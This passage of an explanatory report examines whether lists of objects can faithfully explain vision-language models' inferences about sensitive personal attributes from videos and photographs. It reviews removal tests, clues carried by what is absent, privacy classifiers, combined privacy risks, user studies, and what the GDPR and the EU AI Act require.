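Average colour probably works because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared in close-up. People labelled female also filled 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

Meister and colleagues deleted kinds of object from the list and retrained the classifier, rather than hiding objects in the photographs. The classifier still scored 66.8% with 30 randomly chosen kinds left and 58.0% with ten. The tiny pictures and the average colours come closer to hiding everything, since nobody can recognise a person or a handbag in 49 pixels.

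A list could therefore include every object in a scene and still leave out information that predicts the answer. The remaining signal is weak, and these classifiers were trained to find it, so the results show that a VLM could use this signal, but not that it does. Still, they make it hard to promise that blurring certain objects will hide someone's gender. When the researchers examined a method designed to erase gender from pictures, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background.

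### Written text

An object's name leaves out any text printed on the object. "Book" covers both a first-year calculus textbook and a guide to retirement, which suggest owners of very different ages. In the second case study, the video's stated purpose may have mattered more than any machine in it. The study excluded audio, so the purpose presumably came from on-screen text, unless the model hallucinated it.

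Yang and colleagues tested how text influences models by adding captions to videos, some irrelevant and some written to contradict what the video showed. On questions about events, Gemini 3 Flash kept 91% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 kept 82%, and the open models kept between 56% and 72%. Annotators judged 94% of a sample of questions with misleading captions still answerable, and chose the original answer for 94.5% of those. The captions therefore confused people too rarely to explain the open models' losses. For a judgement about a person, the equivalent test would change the title of a book in the image and leave the book in place.

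### Evidence from absence

A model might infer that a person is single because no companion appears in the video. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on an absence, so there is nothing in the video to mark or hide. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. In its definition, a unit in the network encodes the absence of something if adding that thing to the image lowers the unit's activity. For example, a classifier may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of a similar breed.

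To show that such units are common, they took the 100 pictures that most activated each unit and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG19, an older classifier, average activity was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random control patch. It fell to 0.94 with a patch showing what the unit responded to least.

An ordinary heat map can't show the influence of something absent, because it only highlights what is in the picture. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute maps for the same answer on pictures where the missing thing is present and counts against that answer. For the answer "single", these would be videos that show a partner.

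An attempt to correct a model can also fail if it overlooks the effect of an object's absence. In one experiment, every harmless skin lesion in the training pictures had a colourful patch beside it, and no malignant one did. The researchers trained the model to ignore the patch when it predicted "harmless", which seemed to solve the problem. But when they put patches beside malignant lesions, the model recognised only 17% of them, because it still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Correcting for both presence and absence raised this to 43%.

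These models were image classifiers, not VLMs, but the definition suggests a test that works on any model. The tester adds something instead of hiding it, such as a second person at the breakfast table, and checks whether the judgement "single" becomes less likely. Deciding what to add is difficult because every video lacks countless things. A removal test can also create an absence by accident. For example, editing the relatives out of a family dinner leaves someone who seems to be eating alone.

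### What the model assumes before it sees the video

A model can answer without a picture, so part of any judgement may come from the question and the model's training. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in emotion recognition. Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at recognising emotions whose names are more common in English books (correlation 0.79 across eleven emotions). Models often labelled disappointed people as sad but almost never labelled sad people as disappointed. If the two expressions simply looked alike, we would expect errors in both directions. Word frequency is only a rough stand-in for training data, but fine-tuning on equal numbers of each emotion made the errors less one-sided.

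Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues turned their Shapley values into a score for how much an answer rests on such assumptions. As described earlier, they measure how far each part of the input pulls the model towards the answer it would give from text alone. T is the average value for the words of the question, and V is the average for the regions of the image:

- score = T − [ln(1 + e^(−V)) − ln 2]

The bracketed term is zero when the image doesn't shift the model's answer either way, and it grows as the image moves the model away from its text-only answer. When T is 0.1, the score is 0.1 if V is 0 and falls to −0.52 if V is −1, which indicates that the image overrode the assumption.

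In a test of nine VLMs on pictures that contradict common sense, 96% of the answers in the lowest-scoring tenth were right, compared with 15% in the highest-scoring tenth. The relationship is this strong partly because the text-only answer to these questions is usually wrong. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the score separated Qwen3-VL-8B's right and wrong answers only modestly (0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance).

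A model can score high even if it did not ignore the picture. If it would guess "student" without a video, and the laptop and lecture notes in the video support that guess, seeing them gives it no reason to change its answer. The researchers also warn against using the score for questions that text alone can answer or for ranking models. They have not yet tested it on video.

A simple first step in an audit is to ask the model the question without the video. Suppose it gives "student" a probability of 0.6 without the video and 0.8 with it. Shapley values would divide only the difference of 0.2 among the objects, and the other 0.6 would not be assigned to any object. The prompt can also matter. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues searched for opening instructions that lowered the score, and these corrected 113 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 374 wrong answers without changing the pictures. The best were short reminders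 to look at the image.

### How a fixed list misfiles these influences

The fixed list of objects that Zhang and colleagues gave their model has no place for any of these influences. A model that answered "female" because of slow camera work would have had to credit an object. The following examples show how this could happen with other influences:

| What influenced the answer | What the model might report | A direct test |
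|---|---|---|
| Slow camera movement | A bench that the camera passes | Speed up the video or add shake |
| The order of actions | The person doing them | Shuffle the frames |
| Worn upholstery | Chair | Show the same chair in good condition |
| Words on a banner | The person holding it | Change the words |
| No companions | Person | Add a companion |
| The model's default answer | Any object in view | Ask without the video |

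A removal test based on the same list would not correct these errors. Hiding the chair also hides the worn upholstery, so the answer may change and seem to confirm that the chair mattered. Hiding the bench would probably not change the answer, because the camera would still move slowly. The tester might then fault the model for giving a false explanation, although camera movement was not on the list it had to choose from.

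Free wording solves only part of the problem. The study's main prompts have no fixed list, and a sample answer in them gives the location as "unknown" and assigns 60% of the weight to the absence of street signs or landmarks. The answer lists this absence under "contributing objects", although it could not be detected or masked as an object. The answer does at least state the reason, so a tester could check it by adding a legible street sign to the video.

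## Does knowing the objects explain a prediction about a sensitive attribute?

A VLM receives a video of a living room and gives the answer "has a university degree" a probability of 0.85. With the bookshelf covered, the probability falls to 0.40, and covering anything else makes no difference. If the tester used good masks and controls, so that this result is faithful to the model, it shows which part of the video produced the answer. It provides almost no evidence about whether a bookshelf is a good reason to infer that its owner has a degree.

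### What the bookshelf leaves unexplained

The test does not explain the link between books and degrees. The model may have responded to the number of books, to academic titles on their spines, or to a shelf that looks expensive. A tester can separate these cues by swapping the textbooks for crime novels, or the oak shelf for a cheap one. Such edits identify the cue more precisely, but they don't show why a person with that cue in their living room should have a degree.

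The model presumably learned the link from training data in which books and educated people often appear together. The bookshelf is therefore a proxy, and how good a proxy it is depends on facts about people. Here are some invented ones: 40% of people have a degree, 60% of graduates have a full bookshelf in the living room, and so do 30% of everyone else. Then:

- P(degree | bookshelf) = (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 0.57

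On these figures, the bookshelf justifies raising the probability that the person is a graduate from 0.40 to 0.57, but the model raised it to 0.85. That would be right only if graduates were 8.5 times as likely as other people to have such a shelf, and they are only twice as likely. The removal test doesn't reveal this error because it measures how much the model's answer changed, without checking whether the change was justified. A well-calibrated model would also have changed its answer when the shelf was covered, so the list of objects would be the same for both models.

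Even a statistically sound prediction can be unfair to act on. In a country where average incomes differ between racial groups, an object such as the hair pick in the Priva-See study might predict a slightly lower income. "The hair pick lowered the estimate" could then be a faithful explanation of an estimate that is right on average. It would still be unfair to use that estimate to stop showing the person pictured advertisements for well-paid jobs, because describing a stereotype accurately does not justify applying it to anyone.

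People who post videos worry about this too. For *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers interviewed 17 people in China about what VLMs might infer from their videos. One feared that a clip filmed near Batu Caves, a temple complex in Malaysia, would get them labelled as a local Indian who likes Buddhism. If a model did this and cited the caves, its explanation could be perfectly faithful, and the label would be no less wrong. (The temples are Hindu, so even the stereotype would be mistaken.)

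### What one can do with the explanation anyway

A second tester can check the claim that covering the bookshelf would have changed the model's answer by repeating the test. Explanations that sound deeper are often harder to check. For example, no one could say what result would disprove a company's claim that its model "recognises signs of an educated lifestyle".

*PEAK* (2023) describes an assistant that decides whether a photograph is private. It mentions a similar kind of explanation, that an image would not have counted as public without the guitar. It is unclear why a guitar should make a photograph public, but anyone with access to the model can check whether the statement is true.

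Why a model associates an object with a prediction often matters less for detecting discrimination. Suppose a lender's model estimates a lower income when a prayer mat is in view than when a plain rug lies in the same place. If this happens across many homes, the lender has a problem regardless of how the model learned the association. The bookshelf's effect on how suitable job applicants seemed was likewise objectionable, even without an explanation for it. But an object list cannot reveal every kind of discrimination, as the face-only edits showed.

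The person whose living room it is can also use the explanation. They may reply that the books belong to a flatmate, or that they rented the place furnished. Neither reply requires knowing why the model associates books with degrees. But to argue that the model gives bookshelves too much weight, they would need figures like the 60% and 30% above, which a private person rarely has.

An object list gives people some control over a prediction, as its defenders argue, but the critics are right that it does not justify one. Anyone defending a prediction also needs evidence of how well the object predicts the attribute among real people, which testing the model alone cannot provide.

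### Privacy classifiers that mostly counted people

Object lists have been useful with models much simpler than VLMs. In *Explaining models relating objects and privacy*, Xompero, Bontonou and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that label a photograph as private or public, so that an app could warn people before they share it. An object detector searches the photograph for 80 kinds of object, and the classifier receives only the number of objects of each kind and the detector's confidence in them.

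The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that compares the classifier's output for a photograph with its output for an empty scene and divides the difference among the objects. The objects' scores add up to that difference, as Shapley values do.

The category "person" dominated. A confidently detected person pushed the classifiers towards "private", and in the best of them, three or more people pushed back towards "public". Xompero and colleagues then replaced the classifier with simple rules about people and compared the results on 1,800 photographs:

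| Method | Private photographs recognised | Public photographs recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 70.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% |
| Simpler neural network | 60.9% | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Private if one or two people | 74.7% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| Private if anyone is present | 90.9% | 55.1% | 73.0% |

A one-line rule did almost exactly as well as the best network. This is good evidence, independent of the attribution method, that the attribution was right. The explanation also fitted the errors. The classifiers mostly missed private photographs of documents with sensitive data, and they wrongly flagged public photographs, such as one of an outdoor concert. Knowing that the networks associated people with privacy was enough to see that they would be poor at protecting a photographed passport, even without knowing why they made that association.

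The reliance on people is probably only part of the reason for the missed documents. The detector's 80 COCO categories do not include documents, so no classifier that used them could have recognised a passport. A developer who read the attribution and reduced the weight on people would not have fixed this gap.

Replacing the cue can also replace the old errors with new ones. *Learning Privacy from Visual Entities* (2025) reports on a model that classifies photographs by the type of scene and has no bias towards people. The model labelled private photographs of someone at a beach or a gym as public, because it had learned to treat such places as public and had no information about who was there.

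These classifiers are easy to explain with object lists because they received only object counts and confidences. A VLM receives the whole frame, so an object list can never cover all of its input.

### Hiding one clue among several

If the owner knows that the model inferred their education from the bookshelf, they might blur it before posting the video. This works only if nothing else in the video supports the same answer. A framed diploma in the hall, for example, would still let the model infer their education. Hiding one object at a time would not reveal this problem, as with the laptop and the phone that both suggested a student.

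Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, built a framework for risks that come from combinations. It sorts what a photograph reveals into four levels:

- Level 1 identifies a person without further information, such as a recognisable face or a passport number.
- Level 2 is sensitive or can lead to a person with a little more information, such as a diagnosis or a full name.
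- Level 3 is harmless alone but revealing in combination, such as age, occupation or hints about location.
- Level 4 is usually harmless, such as belongings and the inside of a home.

Most objects in a living room are therefore at the lowest level, although the occupation a model infers from them is at level 3. A tool that chose what to blur by how sensitive each object looks would leave the bookshelf visible.

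The main example is a hospital photograph that shows a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient on its own, but together they may narrow the possibilities to a few people, and an appointment list could then identify the patient. Blurring the wristband would still leave the room number and the device visible.

The framework also gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1. If the most serious clues in a photograph are at level 3, its score lies between 0.292 and 0.514. Removing one of three such clues lowers the score but keeps it within that range. This fits the idea that hiding one object protects little, but the result follows from the formula and does not measure what an attacker could still infer.

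The formula also has a flaw, because one attribute at a higher level always outweighs any number of attributes at lower levels. Tsaprazlis and colleagues illustrate level 3 with postal code, birth date and gender, citing the finding that these together single out 87% of the US population. Yet a photograph that revealed all three, and nothing at a higher level, would score lower than one that revealed only a full name, even a very common one. They acknowledge that some combinations may be more revealing than others, but the score underrates the kind of combination that motivated it.

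Even so, models rated the risks lower than the formula did. Without guidance, GPT-5.2's scores for 6,736 photographs were on average 0.197 too low, and Gemini 3 Flash's were 0.166 too low. Giving the models the four levels almost eliminated the average error. The comparison is not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash also produced the labels used to calculate the correct scores.

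The researchers also selected 100 photographs, most with faces or identity documents, and told Gemini 3 Flash to assume that every face was perfectly anonymised. It still gave high scores to photographs of identity documents, but it often scored medical settings near zero, sometimes after mentioning the sensitive information in its reasoning. Describing the four levels in the prompt largely corrected these low scores. So someone who blurs the faces in a hospital photograph and asks a model whether it is safe to post may get false reassurance.

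Hiding faces seemed to work much better in another experiment by Jin and colleagues, which tested whether models could tell how two people in a photograph were related. Four models chose the correct relationship from six options for 67.5% to 73.1% of pairs. When the faces were anonymised, they were right for only 4.1% to 5.8%.

These figures are too low to be evidence of nearly complete protection. Of the 1,109 pairs, 230 had no relationship, so a model that learned nothing from the photographs could have scored 21% by answering "no relationship" every time. The models may have refused to answer, or given answers that the scoring did not accept. In either case, the result does not show how much the people's posture and surroundings still revealed.

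### What people make of such explanations

Most of the people interviewed for *Through Their Eyes* were students, and each interview lasted about half an hour. The participants already thought in terms of objects. One expected a model to infer a family's income from Nordic furniture, and another said that a payslip in the video would settle the question. A third cited an action rather than an object, joking that anyone who films while riding a bicycle with one hand must be under 25.

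Seven of the 17 described blurring or otherwise altering what they post. One estimated that mosaics work about 80% of the time. Others said that it is easy to overlook something, and that hiding things throughout a video of several minutes takes a lot of work. Ten wanted platforms to do this for them, for example by highlighting logos, faces and clues to location before they upload.

The interviews also suggest a use for object lists besides hiding things. A faithful account of the visual evidence could help people test suspicions about where a model gets its information. One person sent a model a photograph of themselves, found that it displayed their name and where the picture was taken, and suspected that it could read their whole photo album. Another thought that models might collect a user's videos from several platforms. If a model still names the right street when everything in the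 background is hidden, it must be getting the information from somewhere else, such as the location data stored with the file.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that systems highlight the visual evidence for each inference as they make it. They did not build or test such a display, so the interviews show what people expect from one but not whether it would help them.

Jin and colleagues did show people something similar. Their 25 participants looked at eight examples, each with the original and the edited image, the model's inference, a written reason and a highlight over the edited regions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their understanding of why the system had changed the image at 5.77 on average, and how far the explanations supported their trust in the edits at 5.81. When asked which version they would share, they chose the edited one in 106 of 150 cases.

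These ratings are encouraging for the design of the tool, but they measure plausibility. Participants didn't see the examples without highlights for comparison, or with deliberately wrong highlights. If the system had highlighted a convincing but irrelevant shop sign, they might have trusted it just as much.

A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people recognise wrong answers. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to people who cannot see the picture, such as a blind person asking a VLM about a photograph. In one of the paper's examples, a model's answer is that a photograph was taken at noon, when the right answer is the afternoon. The model's explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest a high sun, which sounds convincing to someone who cannot see the photograph.

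The researchers give each explanation two scores. For the first, which they call visual fidelity, a language model turns the explanation into yes/no questions about the picture, and a VLM answers them. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the clock photograph. The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives:

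- contrastiveness = P(explanation implies the chosen answer) / sum of the same probability over all possible answers

The explanation implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implied "afternoon" with 0.72, because it did not include the time shown on the clock. "Morning" had a probability of 0.01 and "dawn" almost zero, so the total was 1.71 and the score was 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning.

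Without seeing the picture, participants judged whether a VLM's answer was right. When they saw the combined score next to the explanation, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. People can evidently use information about the quality of an explanation.

However, the scores worked better on some questions than on others. On a set of common-sense questions, the combined score was on average 0.30 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The method is most meant to help blind and low-vision people, but on questions they had asked about their own photographs, the difference was only 0.06, and for GPT-4o it was slightly negative.

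Neither score measures faithfulness. An explanation gets a perfect visual fidelity score if everything it mentions is in the picture, whether or not it affected the answer. Contrastiveness may be worse for judgements about people, because it depends on what another language model infers from the explanation. If that model has also learned the stereotype that a skirt means a woman, "the person is wearing a skirt" will score highly as support for "female".

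### What European law requires

In the European Union, people already have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

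A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet gave her an explanation that was easy to follow. It said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. This did not match the decision, because according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the actual profile had rated her as not creditworthy.

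The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. In the terms used for AI explanations, the Court requires one that is both faithful and understandable, although it does not use the word "faithful".

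In one passage, the Court comes close to describing a removal test. It said that for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Footage of someone's home is almost certainly personal data about them, so "With a bookshelf in view, we would have approved your loan" is an explanation of this type.

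It is also an absurd reason to refuse a loan. The Court ties the right to an explanation to the rights to express one's view and to contest the decision, and an explanation that exposes a bad criterion can serve those rights very well. But exposing the criterion does not make it lawful, and the Court did not say that such a statement would be enough in every case.

An object list would fall short of "procedure and principles". It leaves out the prompt, the cut-off for approval, any other data that the lender combined with the video, and influences that are not objects, such as the model's default answer. The person also cannot check the list, because the judgment does not give them access to the model. A company that considers the details a trade secret must still disclose them to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. An authority with that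 information could have someone run the removal test.

Many decisions are not fully automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person a right to an explanation even where a human decides, if the decision relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, has serious effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

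A regulation amending these rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article is outside the chapter on those duties, but it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before December 2027. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

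Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the same Act has banned systems that categorise individual people on the basis of biometric data, such as facial images, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It makes exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for some police work. Income, occupation, age and marital status are not among the listed attributes.

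Whether this ban applies can depend on what the model based its inference on. Inferring someone's religion from their face may break the rule, while inferring it from a prayer mat probably does not, because a mat is not biometric data. The GDPR also restricts the use of data about religion, whatever the source. Good evidence of which objects the model used could therefore matter a great deal in a dispute, but a list with the entry "person" would not help, because that entry covers the face, a headscarf and a necklace with a cross.

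| Legal requirement | What a faithful object list provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the system used (GDPR) | The objects that changed the answer | Influences that are not objects, and data from outside the video |
| How different data would change the result (GDPR) | The results of hiding or swapping each object | The effects of changing several things together |
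| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR) | Very little | The prompt, the cut-off and the use made of the estimate |
| The system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | The visual evidence behind the model's estimate | How much weight the human decision-maker gave to the estimate |
| No inference of religion, race and similar traits from biometric data (AI Act, Article 5(1)(g)) | Evidence that a separate object, such as a prayer mat, changed the answer | Proof that the face and body played no part |

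The last and hardest step is to rule out an effect of the face. Even if the prayer mat changed the answer, the face may have affected it too, since the model could have inferred the same religion from either. To rule this out, a company would have to change the face in many videos, keep everything else the same and find that the answers did not change.
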